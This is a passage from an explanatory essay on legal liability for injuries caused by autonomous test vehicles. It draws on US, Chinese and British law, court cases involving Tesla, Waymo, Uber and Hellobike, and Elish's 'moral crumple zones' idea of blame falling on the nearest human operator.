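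### Who pays for an injury

Suppose Ruth's test car injures a cyclist in Mountain View. The cyclist could sue Ruth, but would more likely sue her employer, which is liable for its employees' negligence at work. If a staffing firm employs Ruth, that firm and the developer may each blame the other. The cyclist could also argue that the developer was careless, for example by releasing software without testing it properly.

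American product liability law often makes sellers pay for harm caused by a defect without proof of negligence. A developer testing its own prototype has not sold it, so an injured cyclist may have to prove negligence, which could mean arguing about millions of lines of code. Koopman's 2023 proposal would simplify this by giving the manufacturer the same duty of care as a human driver. The court would then ask whether a careful person would have braked.

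When the driver's seat is empty, the company is the obvious defendant, but a passenger can also help cause the harm. In a complaint published by Bay Area Bicycle Law (2025), a cyclist sued over a Waymo that had stopped beside a bike lane in a no-stopping zone, where a passenger opened a door into her path.

The best recent guide to how a jury divides responsibility is a case involving a customer's car. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, ran through a junction after its driver reached for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car, and badly injured her companion. The jury assigned two thirds of the blame to the driver and one third to Tesla, but punitive damages raised the award against Tesla to about $243 million. In a supervised test, the company would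 usually be responsible for both shares because the driver works for it.

An award on that scale would far exceed the $5 million that California requires a testing company to be able to pay. A large carmaker could cover the rest itself, but a start-up might go bankrupt before the victim was paid in full.

China's approach is simpler for the victim. After a Hellobike robotaxi hit two pedestrians in Zhuzhou in December 2025, Yicai Global reported in *Robotaxi of Ant-Backed Hellobike Hits Two Pedestrians in China's Zhuzhou* that the operator must bear civil liability first, whether the cause was the software or poor management. Other duties remained unclear. A week earlier, according to Jiemian News' *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger*, a passenger had said that her Hello robotaxi hit another vehicle and drove on for about 200 metres.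 Chinese law requires a driver to stop, but she had not noticed anyone taking over, and the company said only later that a safety operator had intervened.

### Who faces prosecution

Criminal liability depends on a person's own fault, and a safety driver is easy to identify. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged only Vasquez. A 2026 driver-assistance case shows the same split between criminal and civil law. When a Tesla crashed into a house near Houston and killed a 76-year-old woman, prosecutors charged the man at the wheel with manslaughter, according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). Her family's civil suit names both him and Tesla, according to ABC News' *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode* (2026).

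Prosecutors can charge companies, but they have to connect a death to decisions that many people made over months. The Justice Department's case against Cruise was about the company's false report, which was far easier to prove than a crime in how it built or ran the car.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will move responsibility for many driving offences from the person at the wheel to the company behind an authorized self-driving system. A prototype on trial has no such authorization, so its safety driver remains responsible and will have less legal protection than someone at the wheel of an authorized vehicle, even though the prototype is less proven.

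### Blame and the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a collision. Just as that part absorbs the force to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system, even if she had little control over what it did. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where official accounts stressed the operators' errors even though their instruments had misled them.

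The Tempe crash fits Elish's argument only in part. Uber had weakened its own safeguards and escaped charges, but Vasquez could have put her phone away, so she deserved blame and Uber did too. In the Miami case, the jury put most of the blame on the driver but still made the company pay. Elish's argument therefore seems to describe criminal law and blame inside companies better than civil damages.

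In his unproven suit against Tesla, Medrano alleges that something similar happened one level up, where a manager was blamed for failing to delegate. "I didn't have anybody to delegate to," he told The Independent.

Responsibility would be harder to assign if an attentive driver ran out of time to intervene. If Ruth had waited a full second to see whether the car would brake for the man between the vans, the cabin video would have shown her looking at him and doing nothing. Her best defence would be her employer's calculation of how long a driver can safely wait, if the company had ever made one.
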